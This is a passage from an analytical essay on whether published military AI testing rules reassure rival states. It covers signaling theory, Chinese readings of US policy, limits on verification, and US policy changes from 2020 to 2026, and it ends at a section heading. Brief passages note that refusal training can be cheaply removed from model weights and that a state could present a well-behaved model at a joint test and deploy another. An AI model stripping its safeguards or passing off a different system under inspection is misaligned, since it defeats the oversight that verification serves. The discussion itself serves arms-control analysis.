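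India matters more to the question of how published rules spread than another NATO member would, because it is not an American treaty ally. It has also fought both China and Pakistan, which, like India, have nuclear weapons. Its 2024 framework shows that a country with dangerous rivals can adopt published standards. But reliability and security are such common themes that the framework's contents alone can't show whether India took them from abroad. Published standards from Pakistan or China in response to India's would be stronger evidence that such rules spread.

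Rivals can also copy published rules without saying so. Among other practical engineering rules, JSP 936 requires developers to keep training data separate from verification data, test the system in conditions it was not designed for, and run regression tests after each update. A Chinese test engineer could adopt all of this without China officially endorsing a British document. Chinese weapons would then be less prone to accidents, but the Pentagon would not know it and would be as worried about Chinese testing as before.

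## Why a rival might believe or dismiss published rules

More careful testing in China would reassure the Pentagon only if American officials heard about it and believed it. The first half of premise 4 is that rivals believe what a government publishes. They have an obvious reason to doubt it, because a state that plans to rush its weapons into service also benefits if its rivals think it is careful.

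### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make without loss, whether or not it is true. "We test our weapons thoroughly" is an example, since a careless military would say it as readily as a careful one. A costly signal is an action that a state would be unlikely to take unless its stated intention were real.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can tie their hands by exposing themselves to a penalty, usually from people at home, if they later break their word. Or they can sink costs by spending money at once, for example on mobilising troops. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war. Fearon left as a puzzle why the models' logic against bluffing does not hold in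 every real case.

A state can show that it is ready to fight by mobilising troops, but it is harder to show that it is harmless. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a future lead in very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They think sunk costs, which a state cannot recover whatever it does later, are poorly suited to this, because an aggressive state gains more from its rivals' trust than a restrained one does and would willingly bear those costs to win it.

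That scenario is far more extreme than a dispute about testing patrol drones, but the same problem can arise in the two-state game. Suppose a restrained state would get 3 from rushing while its rival is careful, and an unrestrained state would get 5. If the rival distrusts the state, both rush and each gets 2. If the rival trusts it and is careful, a restrained state is careful too and gets 4, while an unrestrained state rushes and gets 5. Trust therefore raises the restrained state's payoff by 2 and the unrestrained state's by 3. If a reassuring gesture lowered a state's payoff by 2.5, only the unrestrained state would gain from making it.

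A penalty for breaking a promise works better. If the unrestrained state loses 1.5 when it rushes after promising not to, its payoff from rushing alone falls to 3.5, which is less than the 4 it gets from shared care, so it has a reason to keep the promise. The penalty doesn't reduce the restrained state's payoff, but it works only if breaches are likely to be noticed. If only one breach in four were noticed, the average penalty would be less than 0.4, and the unrestrained state would rush again.

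Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy states can reassure each other with costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for cooperation. Letting a rival's officers watch a weapons trial might be such a risk. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* reports laboratory experiments that strongly supported the predictions of Kydd's model about the direction in which signals change behaviour.

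### Where published guidance fits

A brief on costly signals from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) classes unilateral AI policy statements and public commitments to test AI as ways of tying one's hands, meaning that a leader would suffer politically for breaking them. That overstates how firmly the average directive binds a leader. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain from it. Testing rules are somewhat more likely to be binding, because they also protect the country's own troops. If a badly tested drone killed its crew, their families and members of Congress could ask why the Pentagon had ignored its own directive.

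A directive is also easy to issue. One official, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks, approved the Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, and whoever holds that post can waive its senior reviews in urgent cases. Other measures cost a government more:

| Measure | What it costs to adopt | What it costs to abandon |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Staff time and some freedom of action | Criticism, if anybody finds out |
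| Law | A majority in the legislature | Another public vote, or a breach of the law |
| Budget for testing | Money that could buy weapons | Little, though the cut may be visible |
| Independent audit | Embarrassing findings | A public quarrel with the auditors |
| Invited observers | Some secrecy | A withdrawn invitation, which the rival notices at once |

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues for a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal force. A foreign reader would have more reason to rely on such a law than on a directive if the law was specific. If it required "appropriate" human judgment without defining the word, it would be harder to repeal than Directive 3000.09, but the military could evade it just as easily.

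CSET classifies large investments in test facilities as sunk costs. By the argument about trust above, an unrestrained state might be willing to pay for them too. But a test range also resembles a reducible cost, which a state can recover later if it behaves as it said it would. The standard example, which Patell and Guest take from earlier work, is a government that builds bomb shelters. The shelters are expensive but reduce its losses if it goes to war, so building them signals that it means to fight. Similarly, a test range reduces weapon failures, but only if its owner uses it. A careless military would get much less for its money, which makes the range a better signal than an equally expensive gesture.

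### How much a publication should change a rival's mind

When a rival reads a new directive, it has to consider how likely a careless state would have been to publish the same thing. Suppose it starts with a 50 per cent belief that the other state is restrained, meaning that it will test its AI fully, and thinks that restrained states publish their rules 90 per cent of the time. If *u* is the probability that an unrestrained state publishes, Bayes' rule gives the rival's new belief:

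(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × *u*)

If unrestrained states lose almost nothing by publishing, *u* might be 0.8, and the rival's belief rises only to 0.45/0.85, or 53 per cent. If publishing would expose them to real penalties, *u* might be 0.2, and the belief rises to 0.45/0.55, or 82 per cent. Only the second figure exceeds two-thirds, the threshold above which a state in the stag hunt does better by being careful.

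| Belief before publication | Belief after, if 80% of unrestrained states publish | Belief after, if 20% do |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 53% |
| 50% | 53% | 82% |
| 65% | 68% | 89% |

These rates are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. Guidance that is easy to publish can persuade only a rival that is already nearly convinced. A deeply suspicious rival remains below the threshold even after a signal that requires sacrifice, and would need a second, independent one.

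Publishing more documents of the kind that are easy to publish doesn't help much. If a rival starts out 50 per cent confident in the rules, six such documents would raise that to just over two-thirds, but only if each were independent evidence. A ministry that publishes one document for show would probably publish all six, so the last five should hardly change anyone's mind.

A state's failure to publish rules is also evidence. Suppose a rival thinks a state is 50 per cent likely to be restrained, and that 90 per cent of restrained states and 80 per cent of unrestrained ones publish. If the state publishes nothing, the rival should lower its estimate to 33 per cent. Silence is much weaker evidence when a military is secretive about everything. If a restrained but secretive military would publish 10 per cent of the time and an unrestrained one 5 per cent, silence lowers the estimate only to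 49 per cent. American officials who treat China's lack of published procedures as a sign of carelessness are assuming that a careful Chinese military would publish them.

### How Chinese readers interpret American guidance

Some Chinese analysts compare American promises with American weapons. Zhu (2021), in *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨*, a Tsinghua University paper on military AI and US-China cooperation, cites a 2019 assurance by Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, that people would keep control of nuclear launch decisions. Zhu accepts this as a signal of restraint but objects that the US Air Force was adding AI to the targeting systems of the nuclear-capable B-2 bomber and that the American military avoided the subject. The assurance and the upgrade are compatible, since software that helps a bomber find a target does not decide whether to start a nuclear war, but the assurance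 did not cover the use of AI in targeting, which was what worried Zhu.

Zhu also cites Robert Work's warning that the United States would have to reconsider its refusal to let machines make lethal decisions if its competitors were more willing to do so. A Chinese general reading this would learn that American restraint depends partly on what Americans believe about China.

Two months after the Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09, another Tsinghua paper, Zhu and Su's *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* (2023), discussed it as part of an American campaign. Horowitz had said at the REAIM summit in The Hague that the update was meant to establish norms of conduct and show that the United States was a transparent world leader. Zhu and Su concluded that Washington wanted to present itself as the model of "responsible AI" and so gain prestige in making international rules.

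They also answered an unnamed Pentagon official who had complained that neither China nor Russia had publicly described its procedures for making military AI safe. They wrote that the United States naturally regulates sooner than other countries, including its own allies, because it has more advanced technology and more experience using it in operations. In their view, accusing China of not being transparent only made cooperation harder.

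Zhu and Su object to the directive's purpose, but they never accuse the Pentagon of breaking it. A rival can evidently accept that a rule is genuine and still regard it as a move in a competition. Premises 3 and 4 therefore conflict, because the harder Washington promotes its rules as a standard for everyone, the more they look like a bid for influence to Beijing.

Chinese officials have recently responded to news about American conduct. In March 2026 the defence ministry's spokesperson, Jiang Bin, was asked about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. According to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* (2026), Jiang replied that letting AI "affect war decisions" could undermine ethical restraints and accountability, and might one day lead to the dystopia of the *Terminator* films. Xinhua's *Human primacy must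 be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reported from the same exchange that Jiang wanted all relevant weapons under human control.

In September a reporter asked Jiang about the American military's widespread use of AI in operations. Jiang gave a milder reply, reported in Sina Finance's *国防部：人工智能军事应用应当坚持以人主导* (2026), repeating that people must lead and that weapons must stay under human control and within international rules. Both questions arose from press coverage, and a government that publishes careful rules can't stop rivals from judging it by the news.

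The dispute behind the March question also worried Chinese academics. The American company Anthropic had refused to let the military use its AI model for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the US government told agencies to phase out the company's products. *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Jiang, 2026), a summary of an interview with a Fudan University scholar, warned that the American push to integrate AI into its forces could stimulate a global arms race.

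Some people in China see value in the documents. Zhu proposed that the two countries exchange translations of their official texts and discuss what they mean. When American and Chinese experts compared how scholars in each country defined the main AI terms, they found few differences, though they clearly disagreed about some terms. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese contributor to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, writes that asserting human control is not enough, because in many systems the human only gives formal approval and has little chance to intervene. By that standard, an American rule about human judgment would have to come with evidence of what operators actually do.

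### How American and European analysts read China

China gives foreign analysts less official text to interpret. Its military has released no official guidance on how it intends to fight "intelligentized" warfare, its term for war that relies on AI, and it deliberately keeps the definition vague, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024). *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) also identifies deliberate ambiguity as one of three principles in China's domestic debate, and says this ambiguity helps China balance international cooperation against national security.

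Another of their principles is that the Communist Party leads human control of AI. An American who reads "human control" in a Chinese statement may picture an officer who can stop a drone from attacking. To a Chinese author, the phrase may also mean that the Party has authority over every machine and officer. This principle could strongly restrain autonomous weapons, since a party that distrusts independent commanders has reason to distrust independent software, but a rival learns nothing from it about testing.

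Analysts also look at what China declines to sign. By November 2023, 45 countries had joined the American-led Political Declaration, but China had not. Observers told the *South China Morning Post* that Beijing was more interested in multilateral discussion than in agreeing to limit its military options (Wang, *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*). Given how Zhu and Su regarded the American campaign, China might also have stayed out because the declaration was American.

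The Asia Society's Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch #18*, called Beijing's March criticism of the United States "ultimately hypocritical", because the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is developing AI for war and will almost certainly use it. This doesn't show that China's promise of human control is false, since a military can use AI extensively and still keep people in charge. Morris and colleagues found consistent support for human control in the PLA's own commentary, alongside calls for greater autonomy. Some of the commentators warned that repeated errors by AI could destroy trust in it and weaken commanders' authority.

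What Chinese experts write for each other is probably better evidence than a spokesperson's answer. Bresnick reviewed 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA-affiliated authors wrote 20 of these, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. Many worried that untrustworthy AI could kill civilians, attack friendly forces or start or escalate a war. Bresnick thinks they are unlikely to deliberately mislead their colleagues, but adds that some may have censored themselves and that nobody knows how much influence they have.

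These articles could reassure or alarm an American reader. They suggest that Chinese experts care about reliability, which might have reassured the American commission that expected careless Chinese testing. But the same experts appear to worry that the PLA's standards and testing aren't robust enough. A Pentagon reader could reasonably conclude that China wants to be careful but isn't yet able to be.

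### Why outsiders can't easily check the software

Verification would reduce the need for trust, and arms inspectors have solved apparently similar problems before. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty distinguished two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside. The treaty banned only one, which inspectors could identify by measuring the neutrons from its warheads. No instrument can similarly identify a drone that would attack without permission. Researchers are trying to explain the workings of neural networks in terms people understand, but Fujimoto and Benz judge these methods too immature to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

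Colin Kahl, who was the Pentagon's under secretary for policy until 2023, describes a "double-distinguishability problem" in a reply to Sisson. Military and civilian networks are likely to contain the same AI software, so finding it proves little. An observer can also hardly tell a drone or satellite that uses AI from one that does not. An inspector who sees enough to be sure may also see enough to jam or copy the system, so either government may refuse close inspection.

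Cryptography can solve part of the problem. An inspector could record a digital fingerprint, a short number computed from a drone's software, and check later that it had not changed, without anyone revealing the code. But a matching fingerprint shows only that the software is the same, and the inspector would still need to know what it does. The drone's owner could also rig the computer to report the recorded fingerprint while running different software. If the software changed every two weeks, the inspector would need 26 new fingerprints a year and some reason to trust each new version.

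Even a perfect inspection covers only the systems a government shows. Patell and Guest, drawing on 2025 work by Baker and colleagues on AI verification, write that for highly capable AI, a rival must confirm both that the systems it knows about behave as promised and that no others exist. To rule out secret systems, it might have to track large amounts of computing power across the other country. That might work for the largest models, which need big data centres to train, but a small network that guides a drone needs far less hardware, so its developers could train it almost anywhere.

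Patell and Guest also note that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. An inspector who approved a restrained model would have no assurance that it was still restrained a few days later.

### What a rival could check instead

A rival can check whether the other military has the people, equipment and habits that careful testing requires. It can count test ranges and read published budgets. It can also ask to attend an exercise to see whether operators practise stopping an autonomous system or just approve whatever appears on the screen, though the host would naturally show visitors its best-trained unit. None of these checks requires the other military to reveal its targeting software.

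Purchasing records are useful because militaries have to tell companies what they want. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) uses thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 to infer its priorities for AI in areas such as command, surveillance and targeting. Analysts could search documents like these for test requirements. A request for target-recognition software that specified trials in fog and against decoys would be better evidence of care than a diplomatic paper, because the buyer would have to pay for the trials. However, requests show what a military hopes to buy, and it may accept less on delivery. The PLA could also stop publishing them if foreign analysts relied on them too openly.

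Kahl suggests that the United States and China exchange their testing principles and documents describing their testing process, but no code. They could also notify each other of peacetime exercises with drone swarms and share safety lessons afterwards. Shoker and colleagues would go further and have states exchange results from red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Sharing these results would reveal less about how a model works than sharing its design, and two governments could run the tests together. Shoker and colleagues caution that testers can explore only a fraction of what a large model might do. A government could also bring a well-behaved model to the joint test and deploy a different one.

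Shoker and colleagues argue that disclosing flaws in advance makes a later claim of an accident more credible. For example, suppose a navy has disclosed that its patrol boats misjudge distances in heavy rain, and one of them then hits a foreign ship in a storm. A rival has more reason to believe the navy's claim that the collision was an accident, which would sound like an excuse without the earlier disclosure. However, the navy has also revealed to everyone when its boats are weakest.

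A rival can also judge a navy's care from encounters that pass without trouble. Kahl proposes that both countries promise to require a person's approval for any use of weapons when their ships and aircraft meet in peacetime. Rivals could not see the approval, but they could see how the vessels behaved. Suppose a carelessly tested boat does something dangerous in 5 per cent of its meetings with foreign ships, and a well-tested boat in 1 per cent. The chance of 50 meetings without trouble is about 60 per cent for the well-tested boat and 8 per cent for the other. After 50 such meetings, a rival that initially thought it 50 per cent likely that the navy was careful would think it 89 per cent likely, higher than the 82 per cent it reached after a costly publication.

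If the 50 meetings took a year, the boats' software might have changed many times, so the record would reflect how the navy tests its updates as well as the quality of one version. The record would be much weaker evidence of how the boats would behave in wartime, when they might run in a mode that no foreign captain had encountered.

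## Whether a published commitment lasts: United States policy from 2020 to 2026

A rival that trusts another state's testing this year still has to judge whether the care will continue. The second half of premise 4 is that published commitments last, and doubt about this adds to doubt about sincerity. In the earlier example, a costly publication made the rival 82 per cent sure of the other state's restraint. If the rival also sees a 10 per cent chance each year that a new minister will drop the rule, after which the state would rush, it can be 74 per cent sure of careful testing after one year and 66 per cent sure after two. The second figure is just below two-thirds, the threshold for being careful in the stag hunt.

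The United States is a good test of whether published commitments last, because it has published more on military AI than any other state and has changed its policy publicly.

### The principles of 2020 and the plan of 2022

In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles, which held that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, but they did not assign tasks to any office. In 2022 it published a Responsible AI strategy that assigned 64 tasks, called "lines of effort", to particular organisations. These tasks included building test tools and training staff.

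GAO, Congress's audit office, reported on the plan's progress in October 2026. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished in April 2026. The department had meant to complete 56 per cent by the end of September 2024, 76 per cent by the end of September 2025 and 84 per cent by the end of September 2026. The 35 finished tasks were just under 55 per cent of the total, so in April 2026 the department was still one task short of its September 2024 target.

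That first deadline fell before the change of president, so the Biden administration almost certainly missed a target in its own plan. The plan fell behind without being repealed. By February 2026, the division that coordinates the work had filled three of its ten posts, and its main working-level council had not met for months. GAO also found that the department counted finished tasks but had no way to measure whether they made its AI more trustworthy.

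### The AI strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed a new AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), a six-page memo to senior officials and commanders. He wrote that "Military AI is going to be a race for the foreseeable future" and that "speed wins". He also referred to "the AI arms race". Scharre had urged governments in 2021 to stop using this kind of language.

Hegseth also told officials that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to pursue the goals people intend. Hegseth may have meant only agreement between offices, but a foreign analyst could easily read the word in the researchers' sense.

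The strategy contains several orders to speed up deployment. The Pentagon's chief AI office must arrange for the latest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must treat this as a "primary procurement criterion". A new Barrier Removal Board will meet monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in statute. The AI office must measure how fast projects deploy, how much people use them and how they affect missions. Continued funding will depend largely on the last two measures. Hegseth did not require a separate measure of reliability.

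Hegseth wanted to eliminate "blockers" to a list of activities that includes data sharing, contracting, and test and evaluation. For testing, this could mean removing causes of delay, such as a shortage of test ranges, or removing testing rules themselves. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he regarded the rules as obstacles too.

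Hegseth did not mention the five principles in the passage on "responsible AI", which is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and required models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the department 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, which prevents suppliers that accept it from forbidding uses the law allows.

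Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that the Biden administration's 2023 strategy also called for rapid adoption of commercial models. Under the new strategy, however, the Pentagon no longer presented speed and ethics as parts of the same policy.

Rivals have more reason to believe this document than a promise of careful testing, because a careful military that wanted their trust would be unlikely to announce that it was in a hurry. But Hegseth was mainly addressing his own officials, and he may have exaggerated the urgency to make them move faster.

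### Whether the strategy changed the rule on human judgment

Hegseth's January memo mentions neither human judgment nor Directive 3000.09, which contains the Pentagon's requirement for appropriate human judgment. The memo's text therefore does not support the claim in Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that it "apparently removed" the requirement. Defense One also found no explicit repeal, though it feared that commanders would interpret the omission in different ways.

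Later events suggest that the directive stayed in force. In February the department cited it in a contract with the AI company OpenAI. In June an official defended it to the news outlet NOTUS, and President Trump ordered the department to update it.

But two clauses in the strategy give Human Rights Watch grounds for concern. Hegseth told the chief AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo, and he did not exempt the directive. The Barrier Removal Board's power to waive non-statutory requirements also seems broad enough to cover the directive's senior reviews. The directive lets only the deputy secretary waive those reviews, and it is unclear which rule would prevail.

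### Suppliers who read the same rules

The dispute with Anthropic in February and March 2026 was partly about how far a supplier should rely on the government's rules. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the only limits on a model are those in law and policy at the time. Anthropic wanted to keep its own bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, regardless of what the government's rules allowed. On 27 February Hegseth ordered officials to designate the company a "supply chain risk".

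Anthropic had worked with the Pentagon and presumably knew its practices better than a foreign ministry would, yet it did not think the public rules were enough. It may have expected the rules to change, but it had reason to want a stricter limit even if they didn't, because Directive 3000.09 already allows senior officials to approve weapons that select their own targets.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same day and published part of the contract. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) confirms that the contract cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023, in a clause requiring rigorous verification, validation and testing of any AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment. OpenAI says the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so its models must still meet those standards even if the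 government later changes the laws or policies.

If OpenAI is right, a private contract could preserve a public rule after the Pentagon has dropped it. But only the contract's testing clause gives the directive's date. A separate clause bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This second clause has no date, so the Pentagon could argue that it refers to current policy. The clause may also cover very little, because the directive requires human judgment, which is not the same as human control.

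The contract also protects only against misuse of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's main remedy for a breach is to end the agreement, and a rival government can't enforce it. The company relies more on technical limits. It supplies the models only through the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and runs its own software to check how the military uses them.

### The order to rewrite Directive 3000.09

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. He gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09, and required annual reviews of the directive. He also rescinded National Security Memorandum-25, the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security, which had lasted less than two years. In its *Fact Sheet*, the White House calls the older policy outdated and blames it for "ideological mandates" and for leaving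 the armed forces dependent on single vendors.

The new policy's four pillars are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under assurance, agencies must test their AI and make sure that it is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

Much of this resembles the 2020 principles. Reliability is in both lists, controllability is close to "governable", and the accountability pillar makes commanders answerable for some of what "responsible" covered. Traceability has no clear counterpart, and all that remains of the principle on bias is a ban on "ideological bias". A military would want most of the surviving ideas for its own sake, since no commander benefits from a drone that fails or can't be stopped. Rivals can probably expect these ideas to last longer than the others.

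The memorandum is less helpful on who decides to use force. In it, Trump criticised competitors for using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but he did not include a rule on human judgment. Whether the Pentagon keeps such a rule therefore depends on the update to Directive 3000.09.

Another part of the assurance pillar could weaken OpenAI's arrangement. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that the forces depend on, degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. OpenAI says it keeps full control of the safety software it uses to enforce its limits. If that software blocked a military request, officials could argue that the company was preventing the use of the system. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant exceptions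 for up to a year.

The order could make American policy more or less open. Trump called for a classified annex within 90 days. He also gave intelligence and defence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, for review and publication "where appropriate". If officials published those methods in any detail, foreign readers would learn more about how the Pentagon tests AI than they can from Directive 3000.09.

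By early December, three months after the deadline, there was no public sign of a new directive. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued the directive without releasing it, because Trump ordered an update but did not require it to be public. Foreign governments still have to rely on the 2023 version.

### A headquarters for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon is also creating an organisation that may outlast these documents. On 30 September Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which will speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces, as Vincent reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). A four-star officer will lead it, with some of the powers of a separate military service. Hegseth wants it to both buy and use weapons, and to move decisions and money closer to front-line units.

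A Pentagon memo of 30 November set the first deadlines for the Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December, send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January and have the command partly operating by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation. If Congress does not pass any, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

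None of this changes Directive 3000.09, whose reviews apply no matter which part of the department buys a weapon. But a headquarters that both buys and uses drones will be under pressure to declare them ready, and the independent test office has fewer people to check. The division in charge of coordinating responsible AI had three people. The command's official mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems rapidly and at scale, with no mention of testing. It will have its own career fields for robotics specialists, who could defend its interests for decades.

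The command could also help because specialists who spend their careers with autonomous systems will see more failures than officers who serve in a drone unit for two years. The Senate's draft defence policy bill would create a similar command and make it responsible for developing doctrine. If that command published its doctrine, outsiders would learn more about how American forces intend to use these weapons.

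### What Congress has put into law

Congress has already made one part of the process harder to abandon. The law reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* gives the Pentagon 30 days to report a waiver to Congress. Each notice must describe the weapon, explain the waiver and give its expected duration. It must be unclassified but can include a classified annex.

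The duty to report waivers also applies under "any successor directive", so the Pentagon cannot escape it by issuing a new version. But Congress did not require the Pentagon to keep the reviews. If the next directive exempted attack drones from senior review, there would be no waiver to report. The Pentagon might also avoid reporting a waiver by the Barrier Removal Board by arguing that the board had not acted "under" the directive.

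The Senate's draft defence policy bill for 2027 would close the first gap by writing the review process into law. Liang reports that it would also require appropriate human judgment and "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". O'Shaughnessy and Oyer reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) that Senator Mark Kelly sought the second requirement.

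The draft does not define appropriate judgment as a fixed amount of human involvement. Instead, it lists what a system must provide:

- a way for operators to supervise it and to intervene or end an attack;
- fail-safes that allow manual control;
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge of it;
- records of the data and logic it used to select targets.

These are easier to check than the word "appropriate". An inspector can find out whether a drone keeps targeting records, and those records could later show whether a person or the software chose the target. The clause would restore some of the traceability that the administration's memorandum leaves out. The draft would also create the incident repository, set testing criteria, and forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

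Republicans on the committee accepted the text, most of which came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The House version was much less specific. It told the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind, but let it make more of the decisions.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) reported its draft on 16 June, and the House passed its own version on 22 July. The committee's leaders released negotiated text on 8 December, but the two chambers still had unresolved differences, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). Neither the review process nor the repository was law yet.

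The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) may also restore public access to the test office's annual reports, which the Pentagon withdrew in the summer. The bill has a section on the office with "availability of annual reports" in its title.

### The administration's case that speed deters

Trump and Hegseth think the greater danger is moving too slowly. They argue that rivals are already deploying military AI with little human oversight, while bureaucracy has kept the best tools from American troops. In their view, a clear and lasting American lead, which Trump calls "overmatch", would make rivals less willing to risk a war. Hegseth also concluded from Ukraine that no single type of drone wins wars, and that armed forces need a system that lets them adapt quickly.

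The first step of this argument makes sense in the two-state game, where a state does better by rushing if its rival is certain to rush. But neither the strategy nor the memorandum gives evidence that America's rivals are so careless, and the Chinese experts in Bresnick's review worried a good deal about unreliable weapons. If those experts have any influence, American officials could bring about the race they fear, because Chinese officers who read that "speed wins" have less reason to expect American restraint.

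Speed also does little to deter a rival that expects hurried American drones to fail. The rival has to decide whether to believe American claims about speed, just as it does with claims about safety. The administration says it can have both speed and safety, and Trump promised to "responsibly accelerate" while "maintaining rigorous oversight". The cuts to the test office make that promise less convincing.

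The administration's approach could make war less likely but accidents more likely. For example, a large technological lead might discourage an attack on Taiwan, while poorly tested patrol boats raised the risk of collisions in the South China Sea. Publishing safety rules mainly addresses the risk of accidents.

### What a rule that can change is worth

Events since January support the view that policy made by memo doesn't reassure anyone. Hegseth replaced the department's account of responsible AI by signing one document, and Trump signed another that rescinded his predecessor's policy and reopened the rules on autonomous weapons. With Directive 3000.09 under yearly review, a foreign planner can't be confident that any version will last more than a year.

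But the directive's central requirement, "appropriate levels of human judgment", dates from 2012 and has survived three changes of president. It may have lasted because it is flexible. An administration that wants more autonomous weapons can usually approve them without breaking the rule, so it has little reason to repeal it. More precise commitments would reassure rivals more, but governments would have more reason to drop them.

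The other view is that publication let people see the change coming and contest it. Within four days of Trump's order, Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described it as a move away from "cautious governance first", and EPIC accused the administration of paying lip service to rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth listing safeguards in the 2023 directive that a rushed update could weaken, such as limits on where a weapon may operate. He warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country to make the ally close its bases to American forces.

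Because the directive was public, Gallego could make such a specific complaint about it, and senators could copy its phrases into a bill. There is less evidence that publication helped allies. Gallego had to ask whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons in their territory, and he had received no reply when NOTUS reported on his letter.

The objections had not changed the policy by early December, and not every expert thought a change was necessary. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about a new version, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He still wanted Congress to write into law the human role in decisions about force. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, expected any policy on the subject to be out of date within six months.

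A rule that changes so often can still be useful to a rival that gets enough warning. A military that can update its software every two weeks can also shorten its own trials quickly, so it needs to know only that the rule will hold until it has time to respond, not what American policy will be in two years. Trump's order gave 90 days' notice. Over 90 days, a 10 per cent yearly risk of repeal lowers the rival's confidence only from 82 to 80 per cent, well above the two-thirds it needs.

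Warning is less useful for ships and aircraft, which take years to build. Rivals also get a warning only if the government announces the change. If the Pentagon replaced Directive 3000.09 with a secret text, or its Barrier Removal Board quietly waived the reviews, rivals would not have 90 days to respond. They would have to guess how long the published rule would still be followed, and after two years they would again have too little confidence in it to risk being careful.

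## When disclosure slows a race and when it speeds one up

Even if a rule is sincere and likely to last, publishing it can do harm. A rival might learn that it is falling behind, or an enemy might learn how to defeat the weapons the rule covers. Premise 5 is that these costs are smaller than the benefits. Economists and political scientists have studied parts of this question with mathematical models of races in which competitors gain speed by giving up safety. Some of the models support openness and others support secrecy.

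Disclosures differ in their effect on a race partly because they reveal different things. A government can disclose its capability (how close it is to a working weapon and how good the weapon is), its safety practice (how it tests weapons and who approves them), or a danger it has discovered. A navy that parades a working drone swarm discloses capability. If it publishes the trials a swarm must pass, it discloses safety practice, and if it warns that swarms can mistake fishing boats for warships, it discloses a danger.

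Published guidance such as Directive 3000.09 mostly reveals safety practice. It can also reveal some capability, because a navy that suddenly issues detailed rules for testing swarms probably has a swarm.

The models also differ in whether competitors can react to what they see. In the older ones, each competitor chooses only once. In some newer ones, competitors watch each other and adjust, so the same information can have the opposite effect.

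### When competitors know each other's strength

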